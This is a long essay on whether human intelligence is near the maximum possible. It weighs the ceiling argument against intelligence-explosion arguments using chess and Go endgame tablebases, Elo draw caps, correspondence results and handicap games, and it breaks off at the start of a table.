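# Is Human Intelligence Near the Maximum Possible? The Arguments from Chess and from the Falcon's Speed

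## What it would mean for people to be near the maximum

Defenders of the ceiling argument hold that intelligence has a maximum, that people are already close to it, and that a machine with far more computing power would therefore think only slightly better than people. They usually use chess as the model. Perfect play in chess means choosing, in every position, a move that preserves the best result still obtainable, and no player can do better, however long it computes. If thinking in general works the same way, and people already think nearly as well as anything can, then artificial intelligence (AI) should level off around the human level.

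The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) put the argument as a question, in an essay against what he regards as the myth of superhuman AI. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, he reasons, so reason is presumably finite too, and then "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" In steps, the argument runs:

1. Some problems have a best possible result.
2. Intelligence in general is like those problems.
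3. People are already near the best.
4. So more computation adds little.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. For example, every problem can have a best answer without there being a best problem-solver. Each multiplication problem has one right answer, which nobody can improve on. But there is no hardest multiplication problem, because adding a digit to both numbers always makes a larger one, so a calculator with more memory can always do some that one with less memory can't.

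Even if intelligence has a maximum, that tells us little about how close people are to it. Speed, which is on Kelly's list, also has a maximum, the speed of light, but pedestrians and space probes both move far slower than that.

Even if people are near the maximum, more computation might still add a good deal if it produces answers of the same quality a thousand times faster, or if the few mistakes people still make are the serious ones. And even if there is no maximum, or people are far below it, more computation would add little if each further gain took a thousand times as much computation as the one before.

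### Which maximum

A *task maximum* is the best result any player or agent could get on a given task, however much it computes. On a twenty-word spelling test, it is twenty. A *design maximum* is the best result one kind of construction can reach. Watchmakers spent centuries refining springs and balance wheels, but a cheap quartz watch, which is a different kind of construction, keeps better time than nearly anything they made. A *physical maximum* is the best result the laws of physics allow for any construction. A telephone signal that follows the Earth's surface from London to Sydney takes more than a twentieth of a second each way, because it cannot travel faster than light.

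For any single task these fall in a fixed order:

best human result ≤ design maximum for brains ≤ physical maximum ≤ task maximum

All four are the same number on the spelling test, but they differ on harder tasks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter remarks that the universe might hold enough matter to build an optimal chess player but probably not an optimal player of the board game Go. If so, nothing will ever play Go perfectly, and the physical maximum in Go is below the task maximum.

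The ceiling argument holds only if the best human result is close to the physical maximum. Evidence that the human brain is about as good as brains get would support only part of that claim. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* is about whether neuron-based intelligence has a physical limit in any species. Even if it definitely does, that limit might not apply to something without neurons.

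*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article by James Miles, makes the same mistake in a bolder claim. Miles argues that once shared ideas let people live in groups far larger than any other primate's, natural selection stopped rewarding extra intelligence, so no evolved species anywhere will ever be cleverer than we are. Even if he is right about selection, the point where evolution stops favoring more intelligence may be well below what neurons could achieve under continued selection, and his argument doesn't address what engineers could build.

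Machines have design maxima too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from several lower levels where progress might stall. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits. The best possible neural network may waste most of its computation, and the training data may lack what some skills require. AI could stall above or below the human level because of limits like these, and that wouldn't show that people are near the maximum possible intelligence.

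### Near on which scale

"Near" also needs a scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. If a pharmacist and a program check the same 10,000 prescriptions, and she judges 9,900 correctly while the program judges 9,999 correctly, her score is 99 per cent of the program's, which sounds very near. But she made 100 errors and the program made one, so by error count she is a hundred times worse. If they are ranked alongside 999 other pharmacists who all scored lower than she did, she comes second. Adding 300 slightly weaker copies of the program that still outscore her would drop her to 302nd without changing her score.

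Engineers often use another scale, the average run between failures. The pharmacist fills about 100 prescriptions per error and the program about 10,000, while a perfect checker would never make an error, so on this scale everybody is infinitely far from the maximum. Ord uses the same two measures, the average run between failures and the share of right answers, to show that the first can grow to infinity while the second only rises to 100 per cent. He makes a similar point about chess programs. Measured on the same games, they have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings (the usual numbers for playing strength) and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

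None of these scales is the true one, but the ceiling argument must use the same scale for both "people are near the best" and "more computation adds little". If people score 99 per cent, a machine can add at most one percentage point. Whether that is a small gain depends on how much a wrong prescription harms the patient.

IQ scores can't show how close people are to the maximum, because they only rank people against each other. Test makers set the average of a reference population at 100 and fix the spread so that about two people in three score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means that someone did better than roughly 98 people in 100. If everybody became twice as good at the questions overnight, the next edition of the test would put the average back at 100. Something like this has happened slowly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out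 that scores have risen over the past century (the "Flynn effect"), but that you can see the rise only if you remove the normalization.

Miles predicts that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100. On a test normed on aliens, they would average 100 however intelligent they were. On a test normed on humans, an average of 100 would mean that they matched the human average, but it would not show whether people are near the maximum. A machine that answered every item correctly would reach the task maximum of the test, since the test has a finite number of items. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes IQ as one measure of cognitive performance and chess ratings as a narrower one, and adds that nobody has a general measure that is meaningful across possible minds.

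### The opening positions

The usual reply to the ceiling argument is an analogy with the falcon, which is the fastest animal but far slower than aircraft. People could likewise be the most intelligent animals and still be far less intelligent than machines could become. AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI risk, makes a similar argument in *Human-level is not the limit*, using skyscrapers, bulldozers and airplanes instead of the falcon. The analogy is a good reminder not to confuse the most a design can achieve with the most that physics allows. But it assumes that intelligence resembles speed in the relevant way, which defenders of the ceiling argument deny.

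Walsh takes the most cautious position. He argues against the technological singularity, in which machines would redesign themselves and their intelligence would grow exponentially, and one of his six arguments concerns limits. He writes that physics constrains any thinking machine, though it probably constrains an electronic one much less than a brain. Intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from an observed relation between brain size and group size in primates and puts people's stable relationships at between 100 and 250. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that people are at or close to such a limit on intelligence, and little reason why it must be far above them. He does not defend the ceiling argument, since he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

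In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh by comparing Walsh's arguments with his own earlier ones and criticizing both. He agrees that limits exist. Physicists have worked out bounds on the speed, communication and energy use of any computer, and programmers have completely solved checkers, so no further improvement at the game is possible. But he argues that the limits on intelligence may lie so far beyond anything we could build that nobody would notice them. He says only that this may be so and doesn't estimate the distance, so his argument doesn't undermine Walsh's even-handedness. It does show that we can't conclude that a limit matters just because it exists.

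The two also disagree about speed. Walsh says that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy responds that most intelligence tests are timed, so extra speed would raise the score, and that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of lessons. Given what an IQ score is, I doubt that the point about timed tests settles much. Yampolskiy calls Walsh's claim about the dog speculation, and his own is speculation too.

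Their exchange about diminishing returns is more useful. Walsh imagines a machine that improves itself repeatedly, each gain half the size of the last. Its total progress has a cap, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose sum eventually passes any given number. Both are right about the mathematics, so shrinking gains don't prove that there is a ceiling. But progress can be slow even without a ceiling, since the harmonic sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

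Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is far more confident, writing that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit." His main reason is that the brain has constraints that artificial systems need not share: the number of cells that fit in a skull, about 20 watts of power, neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and limits on memory, reliability and the rate at which information gets in and out. He thinks it very likely that artificial systems could learn and reason much better than we do. As further support, he cites the differences in ability among people and between species, and the tasks at which machines already match or beat us.

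The list of constraints is strong evidence that brains are far from the physical maximum for *computation*. A defender of the ceiling argument can accept every figure on it and still doubt that more computation produces better results. Carlsmith's other evidence bears on results directly, but the differences among people are weaker support than they look. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) raises the worry that these differences may reveal very little about how hard it is to make a human-level mind smarter. The remaining direct evidence is how well machines have done on individual tasks.

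A narrower version of the ceiling argument can be tested because it makes claims about specific tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines left people far behind. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting political events, and in persuading people to act against their own interest, is irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no reasoning can predict from the available information. They therefore think trained people are already close to the limit on these tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats these predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

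### Why forecasters care

Anyone who projects AI progress has to decide what happens once AI reaches human-level intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5) and more efficient algorithms (3), then round down. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They ask whether progress will level off near human intelligence or continue past it, and they don't claim to know.

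If the ceiling argument is sound, it makes sense for the projection to stop at the human level. Otherwise, that level is just a point that the curve passes. Hutter raises the intermediate possibility that the upper bound is only a little above us, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so.

Safety planners have to assume an answer before anyone knows it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists among its five core assumptions that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes what the opposite assumption would require of someone who accepts that human-level machines are possible. They would have to believe that human general intelligence is also a rough upper bound for machines,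 perhaps because for every activity at which machines beat us there is another at which we beat them. That position becomes harder to defend each time machines overtake people at another activity.

More computation would still be useful even if human intelligence were near the maximum. Genewein and colleagues note that with ten billion times as much computation, for every AI system that can run today, we could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Those copies might be no more intelligent than we are, but forecasters would still have to account for how many there were.

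## Why chess has a ceiling and what extra computation buys below it

Chess is about the best example a defender of the ceiling argument could choose. Mathematicians can prove that it has a task maximum. Programmers have run chess programs on faster and faster computers for decades, so we can see how much the extra computation improved the programs' play.

### Working backwards from the end

A much smaller game shows how the proof works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The reasoning starts from the end of the game. If no counters remain, the player to move has lost, because the opponent just took the last one. With one or two left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, every move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five left, the player to move can leave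 three and win. By the same reasoning, the player to move loses with six or nine left. So with ten counters, the first player wins by taking one and then always leaving a multiple of three.

*Backward induction* works for any game in which two players alternate, both see the whole position, luck plays no part, and play must stop after a finite number of moves. The method first labels every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works back one move at a time to the starting position, giving each position the best label that the player to move can reach. Since play can't go on forever, every position ends up with exactly one label, and the label on the starting position is the *value* of the game.

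Chess meets these conditions because its rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture or pawn move stop any game from lasting forever. So either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on the mathematics of chess in 1913.

Nobody has proved whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, though most experts expect a draw. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that White could be sure of at least a draw if players were allowed to pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of the same position, with no winning move either. The proof doesn't apply to real chess, because passing isn't allowed and in some positions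 a player loses only because they have to move.

The theorem establishes the first step of the ceiling argument for chess. Against the best defence, no player can get more than the value of the game, however long it computes. But the theorem does not show how hard it is to find the right moves. In the counter game, a one-line rule replaces all the calculation, though nobody has found such a rule for chess.

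### How far anyone has carried out the procedure

A computer can search every possible game of tic-tac-toe in a fraction of a second, because two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders. Perfect play ends in a draw, and a faster computer would find the same moves sooner. Hutter begins with this game in *Can Intelligence Explode?* He writes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could dispute what intelligence meant or behave more intelligently than the optimal strategy.

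Checkers wasn't solved until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. They worked backwards from endings with few pieces and forwards from the opening until the two searches met. They could skip most of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions because, for each side, they needed only one good answer to every move the opponent might make.

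Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and programmers have worked through only the end of the game. They store the value of each position in *endgame tablebases*, which are complete for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. *Op1*, the chess server Lichess's announcement of the first large public set of eight-piece tables, explains that the next step is hard because there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven.

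Pawns make the work harder still. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, so nobody can label an ending with three pawns before labelling those with two, and so on down. Marc Bourzutschky, who generated the new tables, avoided this problem by choosing positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position already valued in the older tables. He could therefore label this group without labelling the rest.

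The new tables, released in February 2026 and covered in IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026), hold about 5 × 10^14 positions. That is 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach, since a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives. The files take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), and the team sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives. Lichess describes the complete eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon."

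The longest eight-piece win in the tables so far takes 584 moves. As IRLchess notes, this is only of theoretical interest, because it ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But the tables also settle practical questions. Analysts needed about thirty years to conclude that one particular bishop move was the only way to draw an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, and anyone can now look up that answer.

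Extending the tables to all 32 pieces seems impractical. Hutter says that the optimal way to play chess, searching every line to the end of the game, is infeasible in our universe. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^106 years to choose its first move.

A table is far smaller than a list of lines, since many lines pass through the same position. The new eight-piece files use about 1.1 bits per position. If a table for the whole of chess compressed equally well, and each bit took one atom of silicon, the table would weigh about a three-thousandth as much as the Moon. That fits Hutter's guess that the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no table of all Go positions could exist, and perfect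 Go would require a shortcut that nobody has found.

A player can also choose the best move without knowing the value of the position. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece ending in which Black has only one winning move. A strong engine (a chess-playing program) picked that move after running for a minute on a laptop with only the six-piece tables. But it rated Black's position only slightly better, though it was winning. So an engine might play perfectly, or nearly so, long before anyone could prove it. We can't infer from the size of the full calculation that today's engines are far below the ceiling.

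### How draws cap ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Turned around, the formula gives the rating difference that corresponds to a given score:

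D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

The rating formula has no upper limit. Under it, a player rated 1,000,100 should score 64 per cent against one rated 1,000,000. But to score more than 50 per cent, the stronger player must win some games, and at some level of play the weaker player no longer loses any.

Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that a perfect player meets a nearly perfect one who loses 10 per cent of the games and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. The formula gives 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), which is about 35 points. Here is the same calculation for other cases:

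| Games the weaker player loses (all others are draws) | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.3 |

In the lower rows, each percentage point of lost games corresponds to about 3.5 rating points. The perfect player would have to win at least 28 per cent of games against the nearly perfect player to be rated 100 points higher. If a player can hold a draw in 90 per cent of games against anyone, no one will ever be more than 35 points stronger, as measured by games between them.

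The cap doesn't depend on perfect play ending in a draw. If White could force a win, two perfect players who took turns with the white pieces would each win half their games and still have equal ratings.

A perfect player's rating is harder to determine because it also depends on the player's style and opponents. Perfect play only means never giving away the best result still obtainable. If chess is a draw, a machine that chose at random among the moves that keep the draw would play perfectly. But it would repeatedly miss chances to confuse weak opponents, and it might well score worse against club players than an ordinary engine does. Another perfect player could set traps at every turn and beat the same club players almost every time, so the two would have different ratings.

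### Putting a number on it

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates that the highest possible chess rating is about 4000. Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, predicted in July 2026 that no engine would exceed that rating, even on a supercomputer, and explained why in August. He argues that chess is essentially a draw, and that a machine that calculates deeply enough can get at least a draw in any game. Nobody can beat such a machine, so nobody's rating can rise above its rating.

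Friedel's reasoning supports the existence of a cap, but he gives no calculation for the figure of 4000 and calls it his own estimate. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's replies to his questions, including a curve of chess strength that levels off at 4000. The curve adds no evidence, because Friedel had asked ChatGPT to draw it that way.

One reader gave a lower estimate in the comments, based on draw rates. Around 2010, he had looked at how the share of draws in computer chess games rose as the programs' ratings and thinking time increased. Extending the trend suggested a rating of about 3800 for perfect play, though he now thinks 3700 may be closer. Another reader remembered the calculation from an old computer chess forum.

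The reader's method uses the right kind of evidence, since draws create the cap. But his answer depends on the curve he fitted, the openings the programs played, and whether better engines continued the trend he measured with the engines of 2010. Anyone can defend 3700 or 4000, because the theorem guarantees a best result without giving its rating, and there is no measurement of perfect play to check either figure against.

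A third reader pointed out that Friedel's argument is about the traditional starting position. In Chess960, players start from one of 960 arrangements of the back rank, and White might be able to force a win from some of them. The same proof shows that each arrangement has a value, but the values may differ.

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey argues from the curve of chess ratings that computers will probably run into a limit on intelligence in general. He writes that after computers overtook people at chess, the top engines' ratings began to rise more slowly as they neared an asymptote somewhere above 3,500. Howey presents no data, and the Elo formula suggests another explanation for the slowdown. When two players draw most of their games, neither can gain much rating on the other, even if one is much better at everything else. Howey also guesses that the limit for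 computers is "some multiple beyond us," so he doesn't think people are near the maximum.

### Draws at the top

Checkers shows what play near a ceiling looks like. In 2004, three years before Schaeffer's proof, the programs KingsRow and Cake++ played 624 games against each other. They drew 620, and Cake++ won three of the other four. That result corresponds to a difference of about one Elo point.

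Draws are most common in correspondence chess, where a game can last for years and the international federation's rules let players consult engines. Players can therefore put far more computation into each move than an engine gets in an ordinary tournament. In the federation's 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, seventeen players met each other once, and 126 of the 136 games were draws (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins only because one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died during the tournament.

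Ten players shared the title because their games against Dronov were counted as wins when he died. His other six opponents had already drawn with him, so they finished half a point behind. No living player had lost a game in ordinary play, so the title depended on whether a player's game with Dronov had ended before his death.

The next final began in December 2024 with fifteen players. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), they had finished 54 per cent of the games, or about 57, and every one was a draw.

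If one game in forty between such players produced a winner, the chance of 126 draws in a row would be only about 4 per cent, so the players are almost certainly very close to each other in strength. It is less clear how close they are to perfect play. They use similar engines, so they may share blind spots and both miss the same winning move. A perfect player might punish mistakes that none of them can see. Still, if chess is a draw, perfect play can guarantee only a draw, and these players seem to achieve that against the strongest opponents anyone can find.

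Chess engines draw less often when games start from positions that favour one side. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Jouni Uski reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, a leading engine. Only one copy could look up the six-piece tablebases. The games began from openings chosen to give one side an advantage, and 45 per cent ended in draws. Testers choose such openings to produce more wins and losses, so this is not the normal draw rate between top engines.

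The copy of Stockfish with the endgame tables finished 1.3 Elo points ahead of the copy without them, with a margin of error of 1.5, so perfect information about every position with six pieces or fewer made no measurable difference. Either Stockfish already played these endings well enough without the tables, or the players had usually decided the game before reaching them. Even perfect information adds nothing if it improves only a part of the task where the player wasn't losing points.

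Extra computation, then, makes almost no difference to results between the best correspondence players. But doubling a weak engine's thinking time can produce a large gain, because the engine is still far below the ceiling. For most of the history of computer chess, engines were in that lower range.

### From chess to designing machines

The computer scientist Ed Felten used this history to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion in an early 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence. Felten's argument holds even if intelligence has no ceiling, because progress could still slow to a crawl as machines improve.

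He points to a chart of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Playing strength therefore grew with the logarithm of the resources. Each doubling of resources added about the same number of points, though it required twice as large an increase as the doubling before.

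Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Let I stand for a machine's intelligence, and suppose that its skill at designing a better machine grows only with the logarithm of I. Then the rate of progress is

dI/dt = k × log(I)

A logarithm grows very slowly, so the rate of progress does too. After a long time T, the machine's intelligence is roughly proportional to T × log(T), which grows barely faster than a straight line. For example, if k = 1, the logarithm is natural, and the machine starts at I = 2, it reaches about 7,800 after 1,000 units of time and about 104,000 after 10,000 units, or about thirteen times the intelligence in ten times as long. If the rate of progress were proportional to I itself, the machine's intelligence would double about every 0.7 units.

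Growth never stops in Felten's equation, so his argument supports only the last step of the ceiling argument. Felten has studied how the difficulty of computational problems grows with their size, and he finds it very plausible that machine design works as his equation describes, though he doesn't claim to have shown it. He thinks the people who predict an explosion should have to show otherwise.

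The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because hardware and software improved together. We can't tell from the line how many points a doubling of hardware would have added to an unchanged program. Measuring that requires running the same program with different amounts of computation.

The other, more serious reason is that we can't tell from chess whether Elo is the right measure for Felten's equation. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it is for comparing players. But his equation needs a measure of how fast a machine improves its successor, which could correspond to Elo points or to odds.

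The choice makes a big difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computation adds 60 Elo points. Then each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.41, which means that the odds grow as the square root of the computation. If design skill works like the odds, the equation becomes

dI/dt = k × √I

and intelligence grows in proportion to T². After ten times as long, it is a hundred times higher instead of thirteen. That still isn't an explosion. But if each doubling added 120 points, the odds would double along with the computation, and the same reasoning would give exponential growth. With more than 120 points per doubling, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which at least means that it stops describing anything real.

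So the same straight line on the chart is compatible with either near-stagnation or runaway growth, depending on how much a rating point helps someone designing a machine. Felten's argument is strong enough to refute the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it can't show that one is unlikely without measurements of returns in machine design itself.

### Three replies

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, responds to a related argument by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. They argue that many important problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a very intelligent machine will solve only slightly larger ones than we can. Gwern doesn't mention Felten, but several of the replies are also relevant to Felten's argument.

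Computer scientists usually classify a problem by how fast the work grows with its size, ignoring *constant factors* such as whether each step takes a second or a nanosecond. Two solvers whose work grows at the same rate can therefore differ greatly in speed. Gwern notes that better code and specialized hardware can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can also get more computers.

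How much extra computation helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computation can handle a problem a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with every added item, it can handle only twenty more items. Chess falls between these cases under Felten's rule, by which each doubling of computation adds 60 Elo points. A million-fold increase is twenty doublings, which would add 1,200 points if the ceiling were high enough. Under the Elo formula, a player with that lead is expected to score 99.9 per cent of the available points.

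This reply defeats the claim that machines can't get far ahead of people on hard problems, but it is much weaker against Felten's argument. If each doubling of computation adds the same amount of playing strength, a huge head start makes a machine stronger without making further doublings add more. A constant-factor advantage can explain how far apart two players are today, but it doesn't show whether the gap will explode.

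Gwern also argues that an agent can often change the problem. Sometimes a nearly optimal answer is enough. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, programmers have found provably best routes for up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. Closing the last fraction of a percentage point can take more computation than all the earlier progress. The agent can also change its surroundings or its equipment. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that no human driver could use.

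The route example also helps the other side. It shows that a problem can be practically impossible to solve perfectly but easy to solve almost perfectly, so a solver with modest resources may already get nearly all the possible benefit. We have to measure whether people are in that position on any given task. A better reply to the chess argument is that people can often change the conditions of a task. Chess has a ceiling because its rules fix the board, the pieces and what counts as winning. An engineer designing a computer chip isn't bound by rules like these. If one kind of chip has reached its limit, she can try another material or write software that needs less from the chip. We therefore can't infer a ceiling on machine design from the one in chess, though returns in machine design could still diminish for other reasons.

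Finally, Gwern argues that small edges can have large effects. A horse that is a fraction of a second faster wins the race, and an advantage of one percentage point a year is worth a fortune to a large investor. His chess example compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with the engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

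That isn't quite right, because an expected score counts each draw as half a win, but correcting it makes his case stronger. If Komodo won 88 per cent of the games and drew the other 12 per cent, its score would still be 0.94, and it would fail to win the match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

Near the ceiling, the same arithmetic gives a very different result. A player who wins 2 per cent of games against a slightly weaker opponent and draws the rest would finish level in about 90 per cent of five-game matches, but would come out ahead in about 87 per cent of 100-game matches. Small edges add up in chess, but near the top most games are drawn, so it can take a great many for the better player to pull ahead. The correspondence finalists played 126 games without a single winner.

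Hutter writes that even if intelligence has an upper bound, a tiny advantage close to the bound might decide who survives or holds power, just as split seconds decide many sporting contests. He admits that the analogy is weak. A tiny advantage can decide a sprint because sprints almost never end in a draw and the margin doesn't matter, but it rarely decides a chess game between nearly perfect players, because a slightly better position is usually still a draw.

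Small edges therefore matter most where even a small gain changes the result. In shipping, one of Gwern's examples, a delivery company whose planning software removes the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes saves that money every day. In a business with profit margins of a few per cent, that would be a noticeable advantage over competitors.

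## How far people fall short where the best possible result is known

The ceiling argument depends on people being near the best possible result, and in chess they aren't. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the engine Stockfish's Elo rating at about 3700, more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. That gap is as wide as the one between Carlsen and a good club player rated 2064. By the Elo formula, Carlsen should score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish, probably from two draws, so he might never win.

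But the international federation bases its ratings on games between people, while engine testers base theirs on games between engines. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between people and engines can connect the two lists, and there have been few serious ones since 2006, when the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz by 4–2.

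A later test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version running on an ordinary gaming graphics card. That score corresponds to a 400-point rating gap. Today's engines are much stronger. Even if their ratings were 400 points too high, Carlsen would score only about 8 per cent against Stockfish.

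### Masters against perfect endgame play

Endgame tablebases can show exactly how far people are from perfect play, at least in the positions they cover. The rating gap between people and Stockfish can't, because Stockfish itself doesn't play perfectly.

King and queen against king and rook was one of the first endings that programmers solved. The queen wins from nearly every position, and never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. Players had known since the 18th century that the queen should win, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book about this one ending, but players still underestimated how hard it is to win.

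In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against the rook of Belle, a chess machine that looked up the best defence in a table. After 45 moves he realized that he couldn't win before the fifty-move rule allowed a draw. He studied the ending, came back later that month to play a different starting position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He still used at least 19 more moves than a perfect player would have needed.

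Grandmasters also fail against human defenders. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich had a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook for more than forty moves. He was still winning when he moved his king to the wrong square on move 111, and Jakovenko forced a stalemate.

Browne knew that his position was winning, but experts were wrong about the result of another ending, two bishops against a knight. It has only five pieces, including the kings, and generations of specialists had studied it. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position that they believed the bishops could not break down, and textbooks called the ending a draw for more than a century. In 1983 Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, calculated the whole ending and found that the bishops win from almost every position, though they may need as many as 66 moves. The attacker can force the defender out of the Kling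 and Horwitz position.

### Handicaps in Go

Go players measure the gap in skill between two players by the handicap, which is the number of extra stones the weaker player must put on the board before the game starts to make it even.

Go professionals used to discuss how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player, often called the god of Go. A common answer was three, or four if their lives depended on the game. If they were right, the best human players were well below perfect play, but the gap was much smaller than the one between a beginner and a professional, which is more than nine stones.

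Games against programs have since tested part of that guess. In January 2018 FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave a two-stone handicap to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and won. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2016, played three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won one and lost one with a two-stone handicap, and lost the game without a handicap.

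In these games, two stones were not always enough against an imperfect program, so a perfect one that was also good at exploiting mistakes would presumably require a larger handicap. The games are consistent with the professionals' guess of three or four stones.

### Winning from lost positions

Chess players give handicaps, or *odds*, by starting without a piece. Strong players have lost to engines that began without a rook or even a queen, so the engines may at first seem to have done better than the best possible play.

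But perfect play assumes a perfect opponent. If White starts without a queen, White almost certainly loses against the best defence. If so, no move can make the result worse, so every legal move counts as perfect, and White can't use the definition to choose between them. White may still avoid losing if the opponent makes mistakes, but provoking mistakes is a separate task with a different maximum.

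*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows how different the two tasks are. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best replies, and it finds better ones as it examines more positions. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23 per cent of games when it searched 100 positions per move and 35 per cent when it searched 800, but only 25 per cent when it searched 20,000. With that much search, it increasingly chose moves on the assumption that its opponent wouldn't make mistakes.

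Extra computation had been hurting the engine because longer searches made the imagined opponent less fallible. Joshi's method keeps that opponent fallible. After a small number of trial searches from a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes its estimate of how often the opponent will choose each reply. It keeps improving its own moves but draws the opponent's replies from the frozen estimate. With this change, Leela won 37 per cent at 100 positions, 58 per cent at 800 and 82 per cent at 20,000.

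The Leela team has used this method in bots that play odds games online. The table gives some recent results. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Time limit for the opponent | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
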